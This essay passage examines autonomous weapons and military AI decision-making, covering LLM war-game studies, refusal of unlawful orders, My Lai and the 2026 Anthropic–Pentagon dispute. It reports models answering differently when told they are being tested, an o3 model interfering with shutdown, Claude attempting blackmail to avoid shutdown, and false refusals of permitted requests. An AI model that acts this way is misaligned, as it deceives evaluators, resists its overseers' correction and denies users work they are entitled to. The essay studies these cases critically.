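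Ambulance dispatchers have a little more time. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) considers a system that would give dispatchers of specialist medical teams a list of whom to send where. It reports the view that oversight would be meaningful only if the dispatcher had been able to review the information from the call, and that dispatchers would want to see the intermediate steps they would have taken themselves. A dispatcher can also redirect a team already on the road, so there is often little harm in sending one provisionally while she reads the details.

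### Nuclear launch

Few acts are as irreversible as a nuclear launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The firing threshold helps explain why human control is wise here, even though people make mistakes too.

*M* should include only the deaths that firing would prevent. Shooting down a missile saves the people it would have hit, but launching nuclear weapons in return does not stop the missiles already on their way, though it might destroy some that the enemy has kept in reserve. Suppose launching in response to a real attack would save a million lives, and launching in response to a false alarm would start a war that killed 100 million. The threshold is then 100/101, or about 0.99. Early-warning systems have produced several false alarms and have never detected a real nuclear attack, so a warning from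 one system should hardly ever make anyone that certain.

Supporters of automation reply that the threat of retaliation prevents war only if the enemy believes it. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that faster missiles could leave an American president too little time to respond, and that the United States should therefore develop an automated response system. A more attractive version of the argument is that guaranteed retaliation, even after the leaders' deaths, would let them wait out a doubtful alarm. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for roughly this purpose, although it reportedly still relied on officers in a bunker to send the final order.

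Missile submarines offer much the same guarantee of retaliation without an automatic launch. They are very hard to find, so a country that has them can absorb a first strike and still retaliate days later. An automatic system would save such a country time it does not need, and would remove the chance for someone like Petrov to doubt the alarm.

But a president who has a few minutes to respond to an alarm, and one recommended option, is hardly better placed than the officer who has one minute to judge a strike. Requiring a person to decide whether to launch protects people much better if governments also give up plans to launch on warning, because the president can then wait until he knows whether anything has exploded.

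## If machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, should they decide?

The case for letting a ship's gun fire by itself rests on speed. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, thinks machines could one day also obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and in ordinary fighting as well as in emergencies. His argument, which he set out in several papers around 2010, runs roughly as follows:

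1. Soldiers abuse and kill people unlawfully, often because they are afraid, angry or exhausted.
2. A machine has none of these feelings. It also need not protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence before it fires.
3. Engineers could therefore build machines that break the laws of war less often than soldiers, though not machines that never break them.
4. If armies used such machines in place of soldiers, fewer people would die unlawfully.
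5. Armies should therefore develop them and, once they are good enough, use them.

For the first step, Arkin relies heavily on a survey of about 1,300 soldiers and 450 Marines that US Army mental health specialists carried out in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. Fifty-five per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the Marines said they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent civilian. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low levels.

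The survey is good evidence that anger and abuse are correlated. But it mostly concerns attitudes and mistreatment short of killing, so it gives no rate of unlawful killing to compare with a machine's.

Sparrow doubts the third step, at least for now. In a 2016 interview with Ethics & International Affairs, he said that machines might come to identify targets better than people in fast air combat or submarine warfare, but he considered this very futuristic for campaigns against insurgents. He also warned against accepting a whole category of weapons because of what it may do one day. If machines did become better at identifying targets, though, refusing to use them would also harm people. Filler argues that a commander who knowingly chooses a slower or less discriminating human process may have "dirty hands", the philosophers' term for the guilt that remains when every option involves some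 wrong.

### What a fair comparison would measure

Soldiers kill civilians both through crimes and through honest mistakes, and a machine could reduce one while increasing the other. If soldiers wrongly killed three civilians in 1,000 checkpoint encounters, one out of anger and two because they mistook drivers for attackers, a machine that never gets angry would prevent the first death. But if it mistook four drivers for attackers and killed them, it would kill more civilians than the soldiers did. A machine that never fired would kill no civilians, so any comparison would also have to count the attackers who got through.

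Much of the advantage in Arkin's second step comes from keeping soldiers out of danger, which does not require autonomy. An operator who steers a robot from a distant base is also out of danger, and a colleague can take over when he is tired. So the autonomous machine should be compared with a remote operator and with a soldier whose software warns him of possible errors, as well as with a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. If the remote operator did as well as the autonomous machine, the only reasons to replace him would be speed, cost and the risk of losing the radio link.

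The comparison also depends on the denominator, since Patriot's 2003 record looks poor per engagement but good per friendly sortie. Machines and soldiers would also have to be compared on the same mix of cases, because an army would probably give its machines the easier ones. An average can also hide clustered errors, because a hundred copies of one model, unlike a hundred soldiers who make different mistakes, may all fail at the same kind of checkpoint on the same day.

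*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. Aggression in a war game does not show how often people or machines make mistakes. The more recent studies of language models described below compare models with one another, not with soldiers, so they cannot settle whether Arkin's third step is true. An army could get closer to an answer by staging checkpoints where the organisers know who is an attacker, and giving soldiers, remote operators and machines the same scenes.

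### How language models behave in simulated wars

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, choose targets. He ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 with each model. In each simulation, the model played all six countries for 14 turns, and each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, including five on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

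Gemini ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in 16.7 per cent of its simulated wars, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.5 such strikes per war, which would be about 1.4 per cent of the 252 actions a war could include. Drinkall used past attacks on similar places to estimate the likely civilian deaths. His average estimate for strikes on civilian targets or dual-use ones such as railway stations rose from about 17 deaths in the first four turns to 28 in the last five.

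The list of actions identified the hospital, and some of the models bombed it even though they were not tired or afraid for their lives. Removing the emotions in Arkin's first step therefore does not by itself prevent unlawful attacks, at least by a model trained on what people have written about war. Arkin can reply that he never proposed putting a language model in charge on its own. His ethical governor would have blocked every one of these strikes, because a label such as "hospital" gives it the data it needs.

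Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides predicted the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. Payne notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, the result gives reason not to assume that a machine without fear will behave the same way when it is about to lose as it does otherwise.

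Models looked much more restrained when Jensen and colleagues asked them single multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and the models chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent. Part of the difference from Payne's results arises because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon instead of one. The questions also had no winner and no opponent who kept escalating.

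The same models were inconsistent. Each received every question five times, with the options in random order, and gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked for advice once could not tell that a second request might produce the opposite recommendation.

Details that should not matter can also change a model's answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models chose the last move in a contest over a resource, after nine fixed rounds of escalation. Only the language of the prompt varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

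Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify it before use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, with a drop for all 20 models.

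The added sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect in 17 models, while with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12. Chupilkin found that the main change was that success and domestic support had less effect. The relative effect of civilian casualties hardly changed on average. He does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, but an army that used an obvious test could still get a misleading idea of how a model would advise a headquarters.

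These studies are most relevant to a headquarters that asks a general-purpose model what to do next, though the army's version would have its own instructions and documents and might behave differently. They are much less relevant to a weapon that has to recognise a target, because the researchers described everything in words and no model had to work out whether a man in a doorway was holding a rifle or a broom.

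### A platoon leader's mistake

People also get this wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) admits that he did. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour battle. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

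Arkin could cite this case, since exhaustion may well have contributed to the error. But Ramos does not describe acting out of anger or panic, and all his sources agreed. A machine that relied on the same reports would probably have fired too. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, which supports giving platoon leaders better advice.

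Ramos wants a person to keep making the decision in close combat on the ground, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He argues that AI computes probabilities but cannot judge what a child crouching by a road is doing. The story gives little support to this argument, because the judgement that failed in it was a human's.

He then immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Perhaps he deserved little blame, given the evidence he had, but he was still answerable, and his commander could ask him what the snipers had reported and why he had believed them. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) attributes the Zaporizhzhia deaths to a drone's miscalculated flight path, which investigators may be able to reconstruct from computers and code. But to learn why anyone thought it acceptable to send that drone there,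 they would have to question the people who sent it.

Whether a machine decides better than a person is a separate question from whether it is responsible for its decisions, and each needs its own evidence. Ramos was responsible for a bad decision, but nobody holds the F-16's automatic system responsible for its good decision to pull the unconscious trainee's aircraft out of a dive. Test results could establish that a weapon attacks fewer civilians than soldiers do, but they would not make it reasonable to blame the weapon for the civilians it still attacked. A machine's lack of responsibility also doesn't mean that it must always wait for approval, which the unconscious pilot, for example, could not have given.

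### Good faith without anyone to have it

Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, propose a way to handle the mistakes that even a good machine would make. Nalin is an Italian Army officer, and Tripodi teaches ethics at the US Marine Corps University. They want armies to keep a catalogue of which AI system suits each kind of mission. If a commander deliberately uses the wrong system and it does something terrible, the chain of command would be responsible. If she uses the right one and it still produces an unexpected, unethical outcome, investigators would first check whether designers or programmers were at fault. If they weren't, people should treat the outcome as if a human had decided in good faith.

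The first half of this is sensible, and the catalogue would make it easier to prove that a commander had been careless. The comparison with good faith is harder to accept. Ramos acted in good faith because he honestly believed he was firing at the enemy, and his commander could test that belief against what he had seen and heard. If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people, perhaps no person ever held a belief about them. Investigators can then examine only the good faith of the commander who chose the weapon and of the people who tested it and listed it as suitable.

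It would be better to say that these people relied on the weapon reasonably, if they did. That could excuse them, as Simpson and Müller's account of tolerable risk would, while keeping attention on what they knew. The excuse would no longer apply after one attack on a refugee convoy, because the army would then know that its system can misidentify convoys as military columns. Anyone who used the same version again could not call the next such attack unexpected.

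Much therefore depends on what counts as unexpected. Nalin and Tripodi give the example of a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target. It goes to destroy a radar station just as a family drives past, and it may continue the attack regardless. Anyone could have predicted traffic on a road, even if nobody could have predicted that particular family. If the munition cannot detect cars, a commander who uses it beside a road has chosen the wrong system.

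They also suggest that people could safely rely on AI when they see its worst performance as better than a human's best at the same task. This is far stricter than Arkin's standard, which requires only that the machine do better than soldiers usually do. A missile defence system might meet the stricter standard when a person would be too slow to respond at all. It is hard to imagine a machine meeting it at a checkpoint, where a patient soldier on a good day may make no mistakes.

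### Killing for the right reasons

Some objections would remain even if a fair test proved Arkin right. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who wants to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country then fights a just war against an enemy from that group, so he enlists and kills only lawful targets. They think there is still something wrong with his conduct because he acts for the wrong reasons. A machine cannot act for the right reasons either, so they conclude that something is missing from its killings, however accurate.

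The racist's motives are repugnant, but a machine that has no reasons does not share them. An artillery shell has no reasons either, and we look for the reasons of the people who fired it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, makes a choice. They recognise that objecting to autonomous weapons risks condemning driverless cars, which most people welcome but which also make choices that can kill. They can reply that weapons, unlike cars, are meant to kill. That difference is real, but it is not clear why it should matter more than the lives of the civilians whom a more accurate weapon would spare.

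Sparrow made a different objection in 2016. He drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, what we do to a person must express an attitude to him as a person and not just to the situation. A soldier who shoots an enemy can at least acknowledge what makes that enemy a legitimate target. If a machine selects the victims, Sparrow argues, in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether they should live or die. He therefore considers autonomous weapons evil in themselves, like poison gas, and would reject them even if they saved lives. In the interview with Ethics & International Affairs, he compared their use to firebombing a kindergarten to frighten an enemy into surrender, which would be wrong even if it shortened the war.

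Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who helped write the argument about reasons, replied to him in *Robots and Respect* (2016). They argue that the supposed contrast with accepted weapons is an illusion. A gunner who shells a map reference twenty kilometres away may know nothing about the people there, and few would say that he acknowledges each of them as a person. They add that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, sending the weapons is compatible with respect.

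This reply is strong, especially when made on behalf of civilians, who might reasonably feel more respected by an army that took more trouble not to kill them. Sparrow could still say that the gunner's officer had some reason to believe enemy soldiers were at that map reference, whereas the person who launches an autonomous weapon may leave it to find them. But then the objection depends on how loosely people set the weapon's limits. It would count heavily against a drone that searches a whole province for anyone armed, and much less against one that attacks a particular trench.

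The objection also applies beyond the anti-personnel weapons that the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog called for prohibiting. A weapon that targets tanks kills their crews, and if letting a machine select a soldier on foot is disrespectful, it is hard to see why letting it select a soldier inside a tank would be respectful.

Sparrow accepts that respect depends partly on convention, and that people may one day see nothing disrespectful in sending a robot to kill. Many people once thought submarine warfare profoundly unethical, but navies made it normal. He takes the possibility of such a change as a reason to act before the intuition fades, and to strengthen people's sense that killing by robot is disrespectful. Someone who does not share that intuition will want a further reason to preserve it.

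### Fewer mistakes and more deaths

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, an essay published in *Ethics & International Affairs* in September 2026, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that too much of the debate is about how to make weapons comply with the law. She would rather ask whether what armies are doing now is "likely to propel us into a more violent future". In an earlier work, *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz argued that systematic, technical killing encourages people to value their targets less and weakens the moral agency of those who take part, and so endangers important restraints on the use of force.

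If killing becomes cheap and accurate, armies may do more of it. Arkin's fourth step assumes that they would not. The figures in this example are invented, but the effect is simple arithmetic:

| | Strikes | Civilians killed per 100 strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers decide | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines decide, with as many strikes | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Machines decide, with three times as many strikes | 300 | 5 | 15 |

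A machine that halves the error rate saves civilians only if the number of strikes less than doubles. The table also leaves out enemy soldiers, many of them perhaps conscripts, and far more of them would die in the third case.

The evidence on whether this would happen is thin. Greater accuracy can also reduce violence, because an army that can hit one building has less reason to destroy the whole street. But software such as Maven speeds up planning, which makes more strikes possible. The first day of the war with Iran does not prove that it caused more, because staff had prepared many of those targets in advance. Companies may also have reasons to want their products used often. A Carnegie Council summary of an interview with Schwarz describes a military technology industry that relies on perpetual conflict to test and improve its weapons.

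Governments decide how often to strike, so they could prevent the outcome in the third row of the table while still using the machines. If a government adopts autonomous weapons to spare civilians, it should report the total number of civilians the weapons kill as well as the number per strike.

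## Should a machine refuse an unlawful order, as a soldier must?

A government that limits how often its weapons strike could still order a criminal strike, and a soldier given that order would have a duty to refuse. The US Law of War Manual, which Paparian quotes in *When a Service Member Must Refuse to Comply*, states that members of the armed forces "must refuse to comply with clearly illegal orders" to violate the laws of war.

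The modern duty to refuse unlawful orders owes much to the trials of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, where the judges did not accept obedience as a complete defence. UN lawyers later summarised the rule as Nuremberg Principle IV, which holds that a person who acted on orders is still responsible if a moral choice was in fact possible. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a soldier can plead orders only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

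Soldiers do not have to check the legality of every order. The Orders Project (2025), which connects American service members with lawyers, points out that they risk punishment both for disobeying a lawful order and for obeying an unlawful one. American military law deals with this by letting them assume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly not. The rule, quoted in War on the Rocks, makes orders a defence unless the accused knew they were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

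### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. A court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, of murdering 22 people, including infants and old men, and of assaulting a child of about two with intent to murder. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the verdict in *United States v. Calley* (Quinn, Duncan and Darden, 1973).

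Calley said his captain had ordered him to kill everyone in the village, but the captain denied it. Quimbee's summary of *United States v. Calley* lists Calley's three reasons for thinking the order lawful: the villagers had supposedly helped the enemy, they might endanger American troops if they lived, and prisoners would slow the platoon down. The last reason resembles one of the motives Sparrow imagined for his aircraft.

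Calley's lawyers objected to the "ordinary sense" test because it could convict a man who was less perceptive than most. The majority replied that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam must have known that he could not kill these people. Chief Judge Darden, dissenting in *United States v. Calley*, thought the test was too strict for combat and worried that it punished soldiers whose training had made them eager to obey or reluctant to challenge a superior. Punishing them for this would be unfair, but it is hard to see how that argument helps someone who shot infants.

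Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot on a reconnaissance flight, saw the bodies from the air. He landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers hiding in a bunker, and told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they fired on the villagers. He persuaded other pilots to fly the villagers out. Then he reported the killings to his superiors, and an order to stop followed.

Nobody had ordered Thompson to kill anyone, so strictly speaking he did not refuse an order. Some of the men on the ground did refuse orders to shoot. Their refusals kept them from becoming murderers but did not stop the others from shooting. Thompson's intervention and his report saved lives.

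### What happens when nobody can refuse

About a hundred men went into My Lai, and any of them could have refused, protested or reported the killings afterwards. An officer with a swarm of drones would need far fewer people. If the drones apply whatever rules their user gives them, a commander who wants to commit a crime has few subordinates left who might stop him.

The advisory-only view keeps a person in charge of each decision, which is a safeguard if the machine is wrong, but not if that person gives a criminal order. A machine that refused the order would restore part of the check that soldiers provide by refusing such orders. But it would have to recognise that the order was manifestly unlawful, perhaps in circumstances no programmer had listed, and that looks more like judgement than applying a rule.

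A drone that rejects an order to shoot prisoners because the Geneva Conventions forbid it is still following human rules, though not its commander's. This makes the conflict smaller, because the first demand of the advisory-only view is that people supply the rules, and those people need not be the drone's commanders.

### The case for building in refusal

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want the rules to come from public law. They propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should refuse to break the law when serving their users. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would not be worthwhile, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

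One imagined case takes place in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The agents look up his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, disguising the attack as the work of foreign hackers. A soldier would have a duty to disobey this order, but AI henchmen would carry it out and would not confess later in exchange for a lighter sentence.

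Threatening the president with punishment may not be enough to prevent unlawful orders, because American law gives presidents and other officials extensive immunity. This is the strongest part of the argument, because if courts cannot reliably punish the person who gives an order, it matters a great deal whether anyone will carry it out.

The proposal would make AI agents "legal actors". The law would impose duties on an agent and treat its actions as the agent's own, but would not give it rights or make it a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues see a partial precedent in the law's treatment of infants, which is the reverse: it protects them but expects little of them. Many crimes require intent, which an agent may not have. One way around this is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would probably have broken the law. In this report's terms, the agent could breach a duty without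 being morally responsible.

They do not want programmers to translate statutes into code, because language models can already read statutes. Some of their evidence is now old. In one test, GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time. They would require anyone who wants to deploy an agent in government to show first that it follows the law, though they do not demand perfect obedience to every law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that this check should include cases where users have told the agent to break the law.

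*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that a trained model is not code in the ordinary sense, so nobody can reduce its behaviour to fixed rules. A developer can therefore train a model to refuse unlawful orders and test how often it does, but cannot guarantee that it always will. Soldiers' refusal cannot be guaranteed either, as My Lai showed, though copies of one model are more likely than soldiers to all fail in the same situation.

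Boland (2025), in *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, goes further than O'Keefe and colleagues. He argues that developers treat obedience as a substitute for ethics, and that safety tests should instead assess moral judgement, including judgement about when to disobey. He cites Nuremberg Principle IV. He also suggests that companies avoid such tests partly because they would have to say publicly when disobedience is right.

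Boland's examples are poorly chosen, because nobody had ordered either model to do anything wrong. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown command in seven of 100 runs while solving mathematics problems. In another, Anthropic's Claude learned that a fictional executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down, and it tried to blackmail him. Boland reads these incidents as early signs of ethical reasoning, because Claude weighed its assigned mission against the company's authority. But Thompson defied his army's expectations to protect other people, and the Nuremberg principles would not excuse a soldier who blackmailed an officer to avoid dismissal.

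Boland's criticism of the tests stands even without his examples. A system that always obeys would do well in a test of shutdown commands but might also carry out a massacre if ordered to. An army needs to know both that a machine will stop when told to and that it will refuse an order to kill prisoners. These aims are compatible because refusing to act and allowing a shutdown both keep the weapon from firing.

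### When the machine is wrong to refuse

Wrongly refusing a lawful order can also kill people. If a platoon under fire asks for support and the drone overhead refuses because it mistakes the attackers for civilians, soldiers may die while someone tries to correct the mistake. O'Keefe and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, correctly refused 85 to 99 per cent of forbidden requests but complied with only 71 to 85 per cent of permitted ones. Tests like these often include harmless requests that sound dangerous, but lawful orders in war can also sound unlawful.

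Even a highly accurate machine would be wrong in most of its refusals if manifestly unlawful orders were rare. Suppose that 10 orders in 10,000 are manifestly unlawful, and that the machine judges 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It will refuse about 10 unlawful orders and 100 lawful ones. Officers would soon treat its refusals as a nuisance and demand a way to switch them off. The requirement that an order be *manifestly* unlawful is a useful guide for engineers because it implies that they should accept some missed crimes in return for very few false refusals. If the machine wrongly refused only one lawful order in 10,000, most of its refusals would be right.

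A machine may also lack the information to judge whether an order is lawful. An order to strike a naval base in Minab was not manifestly unlawful, and a machine that relied on the same record would have carried it out. A commander could deceive the machine by telling it that everyone had left a village. An enemy who learned what made it refuse could protect ammunition trucks by painting red crosses on them. Soldiers can be deceived in the same ways, but they can sometimes inspect the truck themselves.

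Existing law may not be the right standard either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, so laws written for people may not forbid them. Someone who finds the law too permissive will want to add grounds for refusal, and then has to explain what gives them the authority to do so.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

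That question of authority was central to a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but not those two.

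On weapons, Anthropic objected mainly because it believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

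Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" in a meeting on 24 February, but said that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over his department. When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. A Pentagon memorandum gave as further reasons that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, had asked for an approval role in military decisions, and had become hostile in the press. An official later explained that the "approval role" referred to a suggestion that the Pentagon call Anthropic for permission to make exceptions.

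The California court ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic had presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

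On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on a parallel designation under a different law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably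 take the case.

Anthropic cited the unpredictability of language models as a reason not to let Claude kill without supervision. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas cited the same unpredictability as a reason for the government to worry that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants".

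Neither court decided whether a machine should refuse orders. The two limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. These were false refusals, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency thought they were malicious.

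The Pentagon and Anthropic both have good arguments. The Pentagon argues that a company nobody elected should not decide how an army fights, and Anthropic argues that a manufacturer knows where its product fails and need not sell it for every purpose. Law-following AI would meet the Pentagon's objection, because legislators would write the grounds for refusal. But a machine that refused only unlawful orders would still accept many of the uses that Anthropic's contract ruled out, because American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

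### Refusing, warning and referring an order upwards

A machine can refuse a suspicious order, but it can also warn the officer and carry out the order if she confirms it, or hold the order and refer it to someone more senior. Under Italian military law, which Sergio (2026) examines in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, a soldier must both refuse a manifestly criminal order and inform his superiors as soon as possible.

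A machine can warn an officer that an order may be unlawful without taking responsibility for the decision, because the officer still makes it. If she ignores the warning, the record of it will make it harder for her to plead ignorance. The machine can also refer the order up the chain of command without taking responsibility, but the delay can be dangerous, and referral is useless if the person at the top gave the order. Hugh Thompson's report stopped the killing at My Lai that day, but the army concealed the massacre for more than a year. A machine should therefore be able to refer an order to someone outside the chain of command, such as an independent military lawyer.

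Something can refuse an order without being morally responsible for its actions. The phrase "intelligent disobedience" comes from guide dogs, which learn to ignore a command to step into traffic, and nobody holds them morally responsible for it. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) urges developers to give AI teammates some of the same freedom to disobey. A weapon that will not fire at a listed hospital is simpler still, and the people who wrote the list can answer for it.

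Giving a machine the final say in doubtful cases creates a problem of accountability. A soldier who refuses an order can explain himself to a court martial, which may punish him if he was wrong. If a machine that nobody could override refused an order on its own reading of the law, and a platoon died as a result, the relatives would be entitled to the same explanation from someone. On most of the theories discussed earlier, no present machine could give that explanation as a responsible agent. Armies should therefore limit automatic refusal to manifest crimes that people have described in advance, and have machines refer doubtful orders to a person. When there is no time for that, a machine could warn the officer and comply, much as soldiers may assume that an order is lawful unless it plainly is not.

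Thompson went beyond all three responses when he told his crew to aim at American soldiers. He was right, but he could have been wrong, and he was prepared to answer for it. A machine with the power to threaten its own side could kill innocent soldiers because it misread an image. No one could reasonably trust it with that choice until it was as responsible as he was.
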